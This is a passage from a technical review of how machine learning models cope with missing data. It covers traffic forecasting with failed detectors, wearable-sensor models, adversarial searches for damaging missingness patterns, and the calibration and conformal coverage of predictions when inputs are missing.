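A failed sensor can also spoil the forecasts for working ones. Many forecasting models for road networks combine readings from all detectors, because traffic at one junction helps predict traffic at the next. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this coupling worsens forecasts when detectors fail.

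They used three networks of highway detectors in California, with 358, 307 and 170 detectors. A random half of each network never failed, and they measured errors only on that half. They then removed between none and all of the other detectors, replacing each failed detector's entire history with its training mean. As a coupled forecaster they used SOFTS, and as an uncoupled one PatchTST, which predicts each detector from its own past. PatchTST's error on the working half can't change when other detectors fail, which makes it a fixed standard of comparison. The advantage of coupling is

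A = 100 × (error of PatchTST − error of the coupled model) / error of PatchTST.

A negative value means the operator would be better off without coupling. The last two columns are for latent channel completion, the remedy that Shabanpour and colleagues propose.

| Network | SOFTS, all working | SOFTS, half dark | Completion, all working | Completion, half dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 42.9 | −7.4 | 43.1 | 42.0 |
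| PEMS04 | 62.8 | 35.8 | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| PEMS08 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 40.2 | 49.0 |

In a coupled model, failed detectors can distort the forecasts for working ones. Suppose the model summarizes the network by averaging how far each detector reads above its usual level. In a traffic jam, every detector reads 2 units above normal. If half of them fail and the software replaces their readings with their usual levels, the average drops to 1. The model then forecasts for every working detector as if the jam were half as bad. SOFTS is more complicated, but it also pools all the detectors into one shared summary and passes it back to each of them.

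Latent channel completion repairs the input to this summary. SOFTS first turns each detector's history into an embedding of 512 numbers. The added component predicts a failed detector's embedding from those of the working detectors and inserts the prediction before pooling. In training, each detector has a 30% chance of being hidden, and the component learns to reproduce the embedding that the real readings would have given. The forecasting part trains on complete embeddings as well as repaired ones, so that its accuracy doesn't suffer when all detectors work.

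On PEMS03, with PatchTST's error set to 1, the error of SOFTS rises from 0.571 to 1.074 when detectors fail. The repaired model reaches 0.580 from the same working detectors, so the best achievable error is at most 0.580, and at least 0.494 of SOFTS's final error is excess. The working detectors could supply almost all the information that the failed ones had provided.

A much simpler method removes a large part of this excess. Shabanpour and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, to estimate each failed detector's readings from the others. With half the detectors missing, this lowered the error of SOFTS by 38.5% on PEMS03 and 20.3% on PEMS04. Latent channel completion lowered the remaining error by a further 13.9% and 28.6%, respectively. Ridge regression therefore accounted for about five sixths of the total improvement on PEMS03 and nearly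 half on PEMS04.

On PEMS08, the repaired model's error is about 15% lower when half of the detectors are out than when all of them work. This is strange, because real readings can't contain less information than predictions made from the other detectors. The model must therefore use the complete data poorly, and some of the resulting excess error disappears when detectors fail. All the results are averages over only two training runs.

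Shabanpour and colleagues also switched off the repair in the trained model and filled in means instead. The error rose by between 31% and 38%, and they conclude that training with hidden detectors isn't enough without the repair. But this model had never been trained on mean-filled detectors, because its training always replaced hidden embeddings with predicted ones. Of the two coupled models, only SOFTS was trained without simulated failures, so a fairer test would train SOFTS itself with randomly chosen detectors set to their means.

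Coupling brought only small gains on two other sensor networks. On a dataset of electricity consumption, the gain was 4.4% with every sensor working, and the repaired model kept a 4.3% gain with half of them missing. On a different set of road sensors, the gains were 0.7% and 1.5%. Operators can therefore compare a coupled and an uncoupled model on complete data and, if the difference is small, choose the uncoupled one to avoid the risk that coupling poses when sensors fail.

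The repair depends on knowing which detectors have failed, so it does not protect against an undetected stuck sensor. It also ignores anything a detector recorded before failing partway through the history. When three quarters of the history survived, completion's advantage over repeating the last reading fell from 47% to 9.4%. The test picks failed detectors at random, but Shabanpour and colleagues note that a power cut can disable a whole stretch of a network at once, including the nearest substitutes.

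### Learning from wearables that are never complete

Smartwatches and fitness bands lose data constantly, because people take them off to charge and the devices switch sensors off to save power. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) uses day-long recordings of 26 measurements from five sensors, with one value per minute. None of the 1.6 million recordings was complete. On average, 49% of the values were missing, even after the researchers discarded days with more than 80% missing.

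The model first learns without labels by filling in values that the training procedure has hidden:

1. Cut each measurement's day into 144 patches of ten minutes. With 26 measurements, this makes 3,744 tokens.
2. Mark the tokens that are naturally missing. Xu and colleagues call this the inherited mask.
3. Hide some of the remaining tokens with an artificial mask. For each recording, choose one of three rules with equal probability: hide 80% of the patches at random, hide every sensor during half of the time slots, or hide half of the measurements for the whole day.
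4. Combine the two masks, so that a token counts as missing if either one marks it.
5. Leave half of all tokens, taken from the missing ones, out of the encoder altogether. If more are missing, keep them in the sequence but give them zero weight in attention.
6. Put the same learned code for "missing" in every empty position, and let a decoder reconstruct the day.
7. Compute the error only on the artificially hidden values, since nobody knows the true values in the natural gaps.

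Step 5 removes a fixed half of the tokens because computers process recordings in batches of equal length, but each day has a different number of gaps. This cuts the computation needed for attention to about a quarter, since it grows with the square of the length. The attention mask handles any gaps that remain.

After this training, the encoder stays fixed. A linear classifier then predicts a target such as high blood pressure from the average of the encoder's outputs for the tokens that are present, and no step requires imputation.

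Xu and colleagues tested the result by removing one sensor, or one part of the day, from every test recording. They compared LSM-2 with its predecessor LSM-1, which trains on imputed data and hides only random patches. The F1 scores include:

| Task | Data removed | LSM-1 before | LSM-1 after | LSM-2 before | LSM-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing 20 activities | Accelerometer | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
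| Recognizing 20 activities | One part of the day (average of four) | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| High blood pressure | Optical pulse sensor | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

LSM-2's scores dropped less in 11 of the 12 tests. Both models start from nearly the same scores, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the smaller drops. Activities may simply be hard to recognize without a motion sensor, and the tests can't show how much of the remaining loss was avoidable because they don't include a classifier trained without accelerometer data.

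LSM-2's training also resembled this test. Two of its three masking rules hide whole measurements or whole periods, much as the test does, while LSM-1 was trained with only scattered patches hidden. Mixing the rules also helped on ordinary test data. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, LSM-2's F1 for anxiety fell from 0.683 to 0.637 with only the random rule, and to 0.671 without the inherited mask. Because this comparison added no extra gaps, it doesn't show which part of the method protects against a lost sensor.

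They also found that removing the night lowered F1 for high blood pressure by 5%, while removing a part of the daytime lowered it by 0.4% on average, and they connect this with clinical evidence that blood pressure at night is especially informative. However, their night lasts twelve hours, from 8 pm to 8 am, while each daytime period lasts only four. Per hour removed, the loss is still about four times as large at night, compared with about twelve times in the raw percentages.

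### What the night alone can reveal

*WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse in one test, keeping only data from the night. Its model uses the raw signals of a pulse sensor and an accelerometer, recorded 100 times per second, instead of minute-by-minute summaries. One network encodes 15-second segments. Another combines them into 2,016 five-minute steps covering a week, with a learned code for missing steps, and is trained to reconstruct the week from an eighth of these steps.

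They evaluated it on 58 yes-or-no questions about health, habits and medication, using 11,736 people. They also built two simpler models from the same parts. The morphology model averages the 15-second codes and ignores their order. The behavior model keeps the order but replaces the codes with standard summaries such as heart rate. The average AUROC was:

| Model | Whole week | Midnight to 6 am only | Above-chance performance retained |
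|---|---|---|---|
| WavesFM | 0.767 | 0.742 | 91% |
| Morphology model | 0.750 | 0.719 | 88% |
| Behavior model | 0.729 | 0.695 | 85% |

Night-only data was the hardest condition tested, but the losses were small for a test that discards three quarters of every day. Redundancy probably explains much of this. Participants contributed almost twelve weeks of data on average, which leaves up to about 490 night hours per person, and many of the questions concern lasting traits such as obesity. Redundancy would not help a network that has to detect a single event in the afternoon. An average over 58 questions could also hide a few that can't be answered without daytime data.

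The figures describe a frozen system only if the final classifiers were trained on whole weeks. If each classifier was refitted to night data, the figures describe classifiers trained and tested with the same gap. WavesFM scores highest of the three models in both conditions, so the choice between them doesn't depend on how one measures the drop.

### Leaving the unpredictable part of a sensor blank

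LSM-2 learns by reconstructing the full signals of hidden sensors. Weng, Luo and Shao (2026), in *VCR*, argue that this teaches a model to invent details. Two moments can produce the same readings from the accelerometer, thermometer and skin-conductance sensor but have differently shaped pulse waves. Because those three readings don't determine the pulse wave, a model that has to reconstruct it adds noise to its representation.

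Their network therefore splits the code h of each sensor into two parts:

s = Ph and p = (I − P)h.

P is a learned projection matrix, so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once (P² = P), and I is the identity matrix. Training pushes s to match the other sensors' codes from the same moment, so that s holds what the sensors share, and requires p to contain enough detail to rebuild the sensor's own signal. If the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of s and p is P(I − P) = P − P² = 0, so the two parts are uncorrelated. Zero covariance guarantees independence only if h is Gaussian, which Weng and colleagues assume.

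In a later stage of training, one to three of the four sensors disappear at random. If one is missing, the network has to reconstruct only that sensor's shared part. If two or three are missing, it doesn't have to reconstruct them, because even the shared parts may be impossible to infer.

Weng and colleagues then trained classifiers on complete wristband data and removed whole sensors from the test records. On DaLiA, a dataset with eight everyday activities, the F1 scores were:

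| Model | All four sensors | No pulse | No skin conductance | No accelerometer | No temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, trained on labeled data only | 0.733 | 0.735 | 0.486 | 0.255 | 0.571 |
| LSM-2 | 0.714 | 0.688 | 0.514 | 0.380 | 0.458 |
| FOCAL | 0.750 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.249 | 0.660 |
| VCR | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.721 | 0.428 | 0.625 |

All four models lose the same sensor, so the best score in each column is a lower bound on what is achievable without it. VCR still reaches 0.721 without skin conductance, so the ResNet's fall to 0.486 is mostly avoidable. Without temperature, FOCAL reaches 0.660 and LSM-2 only 0.458. However, every model loses at least 0.32 without the accelerometer, and much of that loss may be unavoidable because the task is to recognize movement.

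FOCAL's results show why a test should remove each sensor in turn. FOCAL beats VCR when temperature is missing and stays close to it when skin conductance is missing, but it scores only 0.109 without the pulse sensor, lower than its score without the accelerometer. The ResNet does just as well without the pulse signal, so that signal can't be that important.

LSM-2 is also less robust in this comparison than in its own paper. The version tested here has about 50 million parameters and works on ten-second windows of raw signals. The study's pretraining data totaled 3,565 hours from 56 people, compared with 40 million hours for the original. Masking whole sensors in training evidently doesn't guarantee robustness without enough data.

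Across four datasets, VCR had the best score in 25 of 32 comparisons with one sensor missing. This lead warrants some caution because each dataset has only 13 to 17 people and because VCR, unlike most of the competing models, had been trained with missing sensors, though not on the labeled data.

### Training on more inputs than the test provides

If a hospital or a watch maker knows in advance that an input will be missing, it can choose between a model trained with that input and one trained without it. In TabFSBench, models trained without the removed inputs consistently did better.

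The opposite result can also occur, as it did by a small margin for Çallı and colleagues' COVID-19 network. Suppose a model trained on sensors all over the body recognizes 30% of activities when only the wrist sensor is available, and a model trained on the wrist sensor alone recognizes 17%.

A tester who used the wrist-only model as the retrained reference would then calculate a negative excess of 13 points for the broader model. The reference would be far from the best possible predictor, perhaps because the broader model learned more about each activity from the other sensor positions. Discarding an input from the training data because it will be missing later can therefore be a mistake. A tester should train the reference both with and without the extra inputs before deciding what is achievable.

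## Does robustness to random gaps carry over to other patterns?

Models that rank well on random gaps often rank well on other kinds, but some of the exceptions are large. Testers often have to choose a model before knowing what kinds of gaps its data will have. If rankings carried over reliably, a simple random-deletion test would be enough to make that choice.

### Choosing a classifier with the wrong kind of gap

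Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of guessing the gap pattern wrong. For each of 64 time-series datasets, they kept back about a quarter of the training series for validation and trained three classifiers on the rest. They then deleted 5% to 30% of the time points from the validation and test series, either as isolated points or as one block, and filled the gaps with straight lines between the known values. Finally, they tested the classifier with the best validation score.

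One classifier, MiniRocket, passes each series through thousands of small filters and fits a linear model to the results. Another copies the label of the most similar training series, after stretching or compressing time to align the two. The third is a random forest that uses ten summary statistics, such as the mean and the slope. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average recall over the classes, in percent:

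| Gaps in validation | Gaps in test | Chosen classifier | Best of the three | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Points | 79.4 | 81.5 | 2.1 |
| Block | Points | 77.6 | 81.5 | 3.9 |
| Block | Block | 67.9 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| Points | Block | 67.4 | 70.4 | 2.9 |

Validating with the wrong kind of gap lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average and reduced it on 49 of the 64 datasets. The average drop was 1.8 points when the test series had isolated gaps. When they had blocks, it was 0.4 points, which could be chance. The drop grew with the missing rate, from nothing at 5% to 2.5 points at 30%.

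The mismatch changed the chosen classifier in 35.5% of the comparisons. When the choice changed, the new classifier was worse 58% of the time and better 37% of the time, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Some of these changes are probably noise from small validation sets. Three of the five datasets with the largest losses have at most 60 training series, which leaves about 15 for validation, so one series can change plain accuracy by almost seven points.

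The difference between the two kinds of test comes mainly from MiniRocket. It was the best classifier in 84% of the tests with isolated gaps, and choosing another one there reduced performance substantially. Validation with blocks made MiniRocket look worse than it was, so the procedure chose it 61% of the time instead of 74%. Wrongly choosing MiniRocket for tests with blocks did little harm, because it was close to the best there too. With a different set of three classifiers, the difference between the two kinds of test could disappear or reverse.

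Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with blocks that don't wrap around from the end of a series to its beginning. The average drop in performance grew to 1.7 points, and the drop in tests with blocks grew to 1.1, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The kind of gap had a much larger effect on the test's difficulty. Even the best of Zhao and colleagues' three classifiers scored 11 points lower when blocks were missing than when isolated values were, whereas Meyer and colleagues' forecasting models had more trouble with scattered gaps. The tasks differ, but whether the gaps are filled in first probably matters too. Linear interpolation restores most isolated values almost exactly, so the classifiers received nearly normal series, while the forecasting models received series with the scattered gaps unfilled.

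### From first place to last

Ferrini and colleagues compared ten graph methods under five deletion schemes, using the same scheme in training and testing. The table shows the area under the F1 curve for five of the methods on the Synthetic dataset:

| Method | Uniform | Whole records | Informative inputs | High values | Class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOODIE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
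| GNNmim | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mean filling | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GSPN | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| FairAC | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

GOODIE is the best of the ten methods under uniform deletion and the worst under class-dependent deletion. Ferrini and colleagues conclude that results under uniform deletion don't predict results when high values are more likely to go missing. Their figures support this mainly for GOODIE. Switching from uniform to high-value deletion lowered GOODIE's area by between 0.08 and 0.22. For the other nine methods, the switch lowered the area by at most 0.06 on any of the four dense datasets, and it raised GSPN's area on Air by 0.11.

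Part of GOODIE's fall may also come from unstable training rather than from the gaps. One of the four datasets, Tadpole, has clinical scores and brain measurements for 555 people, and the task is to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. Deleting 10% of the values by class lowered GOODIE's F1 from 0.804 to 0.553, but deleting 70% lowered it only a little further, to 0.485. Lost information would rarely cause such a large drop at first and so little afterwards. The standard deviation across runs also reached 0.12, while under uniform deletion it was 0.00 at every rate. On Electric, where GOODIE barely uses its inputs, deleting 10% of them by class still lowered its F1 by 0.10.

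The scheme that deletes informative inputs more often hurt several methods the most, although its gaps don't depend on the data values (MCAR). On Electric, it lowered FairAC's area from 0.86 to 0.58. PCFI, which fills gaps by spreading known values through the graph and gives nearby values more weight, fell from 0.79 to 0.52. Which inputs disappear can therefore matter more than whether the gaps depend on the values. The methods also trained with these gaps, so much of the drop may come from lost information.

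### Fewer gaps, more damage

A change in what causes the gaps can make predictions worse even if there are fewer gaps. Suppose the outcome equals a single standard normal input, y = x, and during training the input is missing whenever it is above 0. A model with a missing indicator learns to predict x when it is present and 0.80, the average of the inputs above 0, when it is missing. If the test data has the same pattern of gaps, half of the values are missing and the average squared error is 0.18.

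If a random quarter of the values are missing instead, the missing values average 0, but the model still predicts 0.80. Its mean squared error is therefore 1 + 0.80² = 1.64 on these records and 0.41 over all records. This is more than twice the earlier error, even though there are half as many gaps. The best predictor would have an error of 0.25, because random gaps carry no information about the missing values, so the model's excess error is 0.16.

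Ferrini and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real networks. They trained the ten methods with half of the values missing, mostly high ones, and then tested them with uniform gaps or none. The F1 scores on Electric include:

| Method | Same gaps as in training, 50% | Uniform, 50% | Uniform, 25% | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCFI | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GSPN | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
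| Mean filling | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| GNNmim | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| FairAC | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

PCFI did worse on complete records (0.69) than on records with half of the values missing (0.82). A complete record contains everything that the incomplete one does, so the best possible predictor would do at least as well on it, and the whole drop is excess loss. A degradation curve for this model would rise as the tester deleted more values.

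According to Ferrini and colleagues, eight of the ten methods did worse on Tadpole with 25% uniform gaps than with the original 50%, but only three of the ten did worse on Electric. How much an unfamiliar kind of gap harms performance therefore depends on the data as well as the method.

They had expected GNNmim to suffer most from such shifts, because its indicators let it learn from the pattern of gaps in the training data. But it had the highest F1, or tied for it, in 12 of the 24 shift tests. The expected weakness appeared on Tadpole after training with class-dependent gaps, which helped to reveal the diagnosis. GNNmim's F1 fell from 0.83 when tested with those gaps at 50% to 0.75 with uniform gaps at 25%. Rossi and colleagues' method, which has no indicators, stayed at 0.80.

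### A check on natural gaps

Ferrini and colleagues tested whether indicators also help with gaps that were already in the data, using RelBench, a collection of large databases with missing entries. The other methods can't run on these databases, so the researchers compared one network with mean filling against the same network with indicators added.

The indicators helped in all four tasks where more than 9% of values were missing. In three of them, they reduced the average absolute error by 1% to 12%, and in the fourth they raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.768. In a fifth task, with only 0.07% of values missing, they made no real difference. Each result averages three runs, and the smallest improvements are not much larger than the variation between runs.

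This agrees with the tests on injected gaps, where GNNmim did at least as well as mean filling in all 20 combinations of dataset and scheme. This one comparison therefore holds for both artificial and natural gaps. The ranking of the other methods might not carry over, and this check did not deliberately change the kind of gap after training.

### Searching for the worst pattern

All of these tests use schemes that someone wrote down in advance. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, introduce SAVAGE, a program that searches for the most damaging scheme. Each candidate is a readable rule with a probability attached. In one of their examples, a lender's repayment records are missing with 95% probability for minority applicants whom it rejected. For missing values, the search works as follows:

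1. Choose a column that will lose values, and another column that decides which rows lose them.
2. Let an optimizer propose ranges and a deletion probability for the rule.
3. Delete the matching values from the training data, rerun the whole pipeline, including imputation and training, and score the new model on the test data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, favoring settings that resemble the most damaging ones so far.
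5. Keep the most damaging rules, extend each of them by one more column, and start again from step 2. Stop when the damage no longer grows or the rules reach a maximum length.

The user can cap the share of affected rows and exclude rules that seem unrealistic. To save time, SAVAGE considers only rules that involve both the column losing values and the outcome. In a check on employee records, this cut the number of column combinations from 5,619 to 1,769. The remaining combinations included all 16 that lowered AUROC by at least 0.24, so the worst gaps were all MNAR and related to the outcome.

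The table shows AUROC on Adult, a dataset for predicting high incomes. The figures for random deletion are the worst of 100 attempts.

| Rows affected | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, SAVAGE | Neural network, random | Neural network, SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

Random deletion did no visible harm at any deletion rate, while SAVAGE pushed both models' AUC below 0.5, which means they ranked people with high incomes below the others more often than above them. The version of Adult in this study has only three columns, so damaging one matters a great deal. The damage was smaller on a dataset of police stops with 14 columns, none of them very predictive.

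Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE with the rules that Arif Khan and colleagues had written by hand for a diabetes dataset. A model trained on the complete data had an F1 of 0.95. With 10% of the rows affected, the hand-written rules lowered it to 0.88 and SAVAGE lowered it to 0.81. With 30% affected, F1 was 0.87 under the hand-written rules and 0.36 under SAVAGE. SAVAGE's rule at the 10% rate deleted values for people who had type 2 diabetes, no diabetic relatives and at most two pregnancies.

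Two things may exaggerate this contrast. SAVAGE could use the diagnosis in its rule, and the hand-written rules did not. The search also scores its candidates on the test set, so the lowest score among many candidates may be partly due to chance, especially with only 905 records. But the search doesn't try every rule, so a worse one may exist.

### Damaged training data and damaged test data

SAVAGE deletes values from the training data and usually leaves the test data complete, so it measures how badly a model can learn from biased records. Its results are not degradation curves, which come from stress tests of how well a trained, frozen model copes with incomplete records.

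The two can give very different answers, as a small example shows. Of 100 graduates, 60 have a high income, and of 100 people without a degree, 20 do. A model predicts income from education alone, and the software fills every gap with "no degree". The tester deletes 50 of the 200 education entries, either at random or only from graduates with high incomes. The AUROC is:

| Entries deleted | From the training data only | From the test data only |
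|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 at random | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 50 from graduates with high incomes | 0.29 | 0.40 |

After random deletion from the training data, 60% of the recorded graduates still have high incomes, compared with 28% of the rest. The model still ranks graduates higher, so its score on complete test data doesn't change. This may be why random deletion had no effect on Adult. After targeted deletion, only 20% of the recorded graduates have high incomes, compared with 47% of the rest, so the model learns the relationship backwards and applies it to everybody.

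Randomly deleting values from the test data lowers the score because the frozen model treats some graduates as people without degrees. Zhu and colleagues' finding that random gaps are harmless therefore doesn't apply to random gaps at test time. Unlike the usual design, their diabetes experiment also had random gaps in the test data.

The same search would run much faster on a frozen model because it wouldn't have to retrain anything. The tester would need to decide whether the rules for hiding values may use the test records' true outcomes. If they may, the search can always hide the most useful values for the patients whose predictions depend on them, and the result may not reflect any real hospital.

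### Are real gaps predictable?

Zhu and colleagues defend targeted rules with evidence from 398 public census tables, in which more than 1,100 columns have missing values. For each column, they trained a model to predict from the other columns whether a value was missing. The F1 score was above 0.9 for 91% of the columns, so they conclude that the gaps are mostly systematic.

The F1 scores are hard to interpret without the share of missing values in each column. If a share π of the entries belongs to the class that counts as positive, a model that always predicts this class has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

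2π / (1 + π).

Always answering "missing" gives an F1 score above 0.9 once the share of missing values, π, is above about 82%. In a column with 85% missing, it scores 0.92 without using the other columns. If "present" is the positive class, always answering "present" gets the same score in a column with 15% missing. AUROC would have avoided the problem because it is 0.5 for any constant answer.

Even if the gaps are as predictable as the scores suggest, they may not resemble those made by SAVAGE's most damaging rules, which depend on the missing value itself and on the outcome. Gaps that can be predicted from other columns aren't MCAR, but such predictability is expected of MAR gaps, for example when people without children are instructed to skip a question on a form. The census result supports testing with more than uniform deletion, but it doesn't show how often rules like SAVAGE's most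 damaging ones occur.

### When a model moves to another hospital

In Çallı and colleagues' COVID-19 data, patients with a missing D-dimer result were more likely to have COVID-19 at the training hospital but less likely to have it at the test hospital. Deleting values at random never reproduces this kind of change.

At the training hospital, 20% of the patients without COVID-19 had a result, compared with 3% of those with it. Deleting half of these results at random would leave 10% and 1.5%. Random deletion preserves the ratio between these shares, whatever fraction is deleted, so it can't reverse what a recorded result means. It makes a gap less informative but never turns it into evidence for the opposite outcome. A tester could only have anticipated this reversal by deleting values according to the outcome or by looking at the new hospital's records.

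Studies of clinical models describe other sources of change. You et al. note that gaps can reflect how a hospital organizes care and who has access to its tests. Tsvetanova et al. point out that validation studies often handle missing values differently from the original development studies, and that both can differ from how missing values are handled when the model is in use. A model could then do worse at a new hospital because of the imputation software used there, even if the gaps were the same.

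*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* tests a possible remedy on MIMIC-III. Its network predicts survival while also modeling when doctors take measurements and which ones they skip. It performed and transferred better than models that ignore this process. MIMIC-III comes from a single hospital, so this result can't replace a test at a second hospital.

In real cancer genetics data, whole inputs are often missing because hospitals sequence different sets of genes. Yavuz and colleagues found that their network did slightly worse on a US lung cancer cohort with such gaps than on patients with complete data at other hospitals, but the difference may come from differences between the patients. Deleting the same mutations from the complete data would show how much of the drop the gaps explain.

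The most convincing study would use simulated gaps to forecast a model's drop in performance before it moves to a new hospital, then compare the forecast with the actual drop there. You et al. say they did not evaluate clinical deployment, so their work can't provide this comparison.

### What each kind of test can show

A random-deletion test is most informative when a model fails it. Random gaps carry no information and are equally likely for every patient, so a large excess loss points to a basic problem, such as a bad placeholder. Passing is much less informative. In the education example, you couldn't predict the score of 0.40 under targeted deletion from the 0.66 under random deletion.

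A test with realistic gaps can estimate how well a model will do in a particular place if the tester reproduces the rate, arrangement and cause of that place's gaps. Masks copied from a hospital's records reproduce the rate and arrangement but not the cause. If a tester had copied D-dimer gaps between randomly chosen patients, the test would not have shown the reversal.

Worst-case searches can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test, and their readable rules let a doctor or engineer judge whether such gaps could occur. A model that does well in a thorough search is probably robust to the kinds of rules the search covered. But a bad result doesn't show how likely the damaging pattern is. If one hospital in ten had the targeted gaps from the education example and the rest had random ones, the average AUROC would be about 0.63, much closer to the random result than to the worst one.

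## Do confidence and fairness hold up as data disappear?

A model that loses its most useful input usually makes larger errors, and its stated confidence should fall to match. Predicted probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of death of 20% should die. Accuracy and AUROC can't detect a loss of calibration, because accuracy depends only on the final answers and AUROC only on the ranking of patients. For numerical predictions, a model can give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals.

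### Intervals that stay too narrow

We can add noise to the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.8, so that y = x₁ + x₂ + e, where e has a variance of 0.25. With both inputs present, the 90% interval is x₁ + x₂ ± 0.82. If x₂ is missing and the software replaces it with its mean of 0, the interval becomes x₁ ± 0.82. Its width hasn't changed, but the error now includes x₂, so coverage falls from 90% to 54%.

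A better imputation method corrects the center of the interval but not its width. Replacing the missing x₂ with 0.8x₁ gives the best possible prediction, 1.8x₁, but an interval of ±0.82 around it covers only 71% of the true values because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimate of x₂. The correct half-width is 1.645 × √(0.36 + 0.25) = 1.28, where 0.36 is the remaining variance of x₂.

Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, prove a general version of this for linear data with MCAR gaps and a linear model that predicts the two ends of the interval. If the filled-in values are right on average, the intervals have the same average width for every mask. This applies to mean filling, regression imputation, and even filling each gap with one random plausible value. They suggest adding missing indicators so that the model can learn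 a different width for each mask.

Classifiers have a similar problem. As *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains, the correct probability is an average over every value the missing input could have, whereas mean filling uses only one. Suppose a patient's risk is 99% if a test is positive and 27% if it is negative, and both results are equally likely. Without the test, the risk is 63%. If the model is a logistic regression that codes the results as +1 and −1, mean filling enters a 0 and gives a predicted risk of 86%.

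### Coverage that holds only on average

Conformal prediction is a popular way to correct intervals with records that the model didn't train on. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Measure its errors on another part, the calibration set.
3. Find the size that about 90% of these errors don't exceed.
4. Use that size as the half-width of the interval for every new record.

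With n calibration records, coverage is at least 90% and normally at most 90% + 1/(n + 1). This guarantee requires the calibration and test records to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) prove that the guarantee holds for any cause of missingness and nearly any imputation method, as long as the imputation treats calibration and test records alike.

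However, the guarantee holds only on average over all masks. Suppose x₂ is missing from 20% of the records in the example, and the software fills it with 0.8x₁. The conformal interval then has a half-width of 0.92 and covers 93% of the complete records and 76% of the incomplete ones, or 90% overall. If a tester deletes more values until 60% of the test records lack x₂, overall coverage falls to 83%. The guarantee no longer applies because the calibration records have fewer gaps than the test records.

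Zaffran and colleagues found the same weakness in a neural network that predicts both ends of the interval and receives missing indicators. They simulated ten inputs, each missing 20% of the time. After conformal correction, average coverage was on target, but coverage fell below 90% for records with many missing inputs. The intervals hardly widened as inputs went missing, despite the indicators. In one test, the network had only 500 training records for 1,024 possible masks. More training data helped, but even with large training sets, coverage for the worst mask stayed below 90%. They also removed values from six real datasets, and on three, coverage for the worst mask was far below 90%.

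### Deleting values from the calibration records

Their correction applies the tester's own operation, deletion, to the calibration set. For a new patient without glucose and sodium readings, it works like this:

1. Keep the calibration records that have no gaps except in glucose or sodium.
2. Delete both readings from all of these records.
3. Fill the gaps, run the trained model and measure its errors.
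4. Set the width of the new patient's interval from these errors.

This version, CP-MDA-Exact, guarantees 90% coverage for each mask separately if the gaps are MCAR and the mask adds no information about the outcome beyond the complete inputs. The guarantee therefore holds even when more values are randomly deleted at test time, since this changes how common each mask is but not the coverage within it.

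But step 1 can leave too few records. If each of ten inputs is missing 40% of the time, only 0.6% of records are complete, so a calibration set of 250 has one or two records that match a patient with no missing inputs. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine matching records. In this setting, CP-MDA-Exact produced infinitely wide intervals more than half the time.

A second version, CP-MDA-Nested, keeps every calibration record. If a record also lacks a heart rate, the method compares it with a temporary copy of the new patient's record with the heart rate deleted too. This gives finite intervals, but they are wider than necessary. In their 2024 paper, Zaffran and colleagues used only calibration records with at most two extra missing values, which shortened the intervals by nearly 9.5%. The proven coverage of this variant is only 80% when the target is 90%, although it reached the target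 in their experiments.

The 2023 paper also tests both corrections on the records of 28,855 trauma patients, where values were missing naturally. The task was to predict blood platelet levels from seven inputs, with 7% of the values missing on average. Ordinary conformal prediction exceeded 90% coverage overall but fell below that for patients with complete records, the opposite of the pattern in the simulation. Both corrections raised coverage for these patients above 90%. The comparison left out seven masks with too few patients, so it doesn't show how well the corrections work for rare masks.

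Rare masks are difficult for any method. Zaffran and colleagues prove that if a method guarantees 90% coverage for every mask in every possible population, then its interval for a mask with probability p is infinite with a probability of at least

0.9 − p√(n + 1),

where n is the number of training and calibration records. For a mask that occurs once in 1,000 records, and n = 750, this is 87%. The reason is that two populations could differ only in the outcomes of patients with this mask, and 750 records would rarely reveal which population they came from. Useful intervals for rare masks therefore require assumptions about why values are missing.

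The correction can still work when its assumptions fail. It maintained coverage for each mask in 16 simulated settings where values were missing at random (MAR) or not at random (MNAR). It failed to do so when the outcome depended on the mask itself and the inputs were uncorrelated, which kept imputation from recovering the missing values. Hospital records may resemble this case, since a missing test can reflect a doctor's judgment of the patient.

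### Other corrections, and declining to answer

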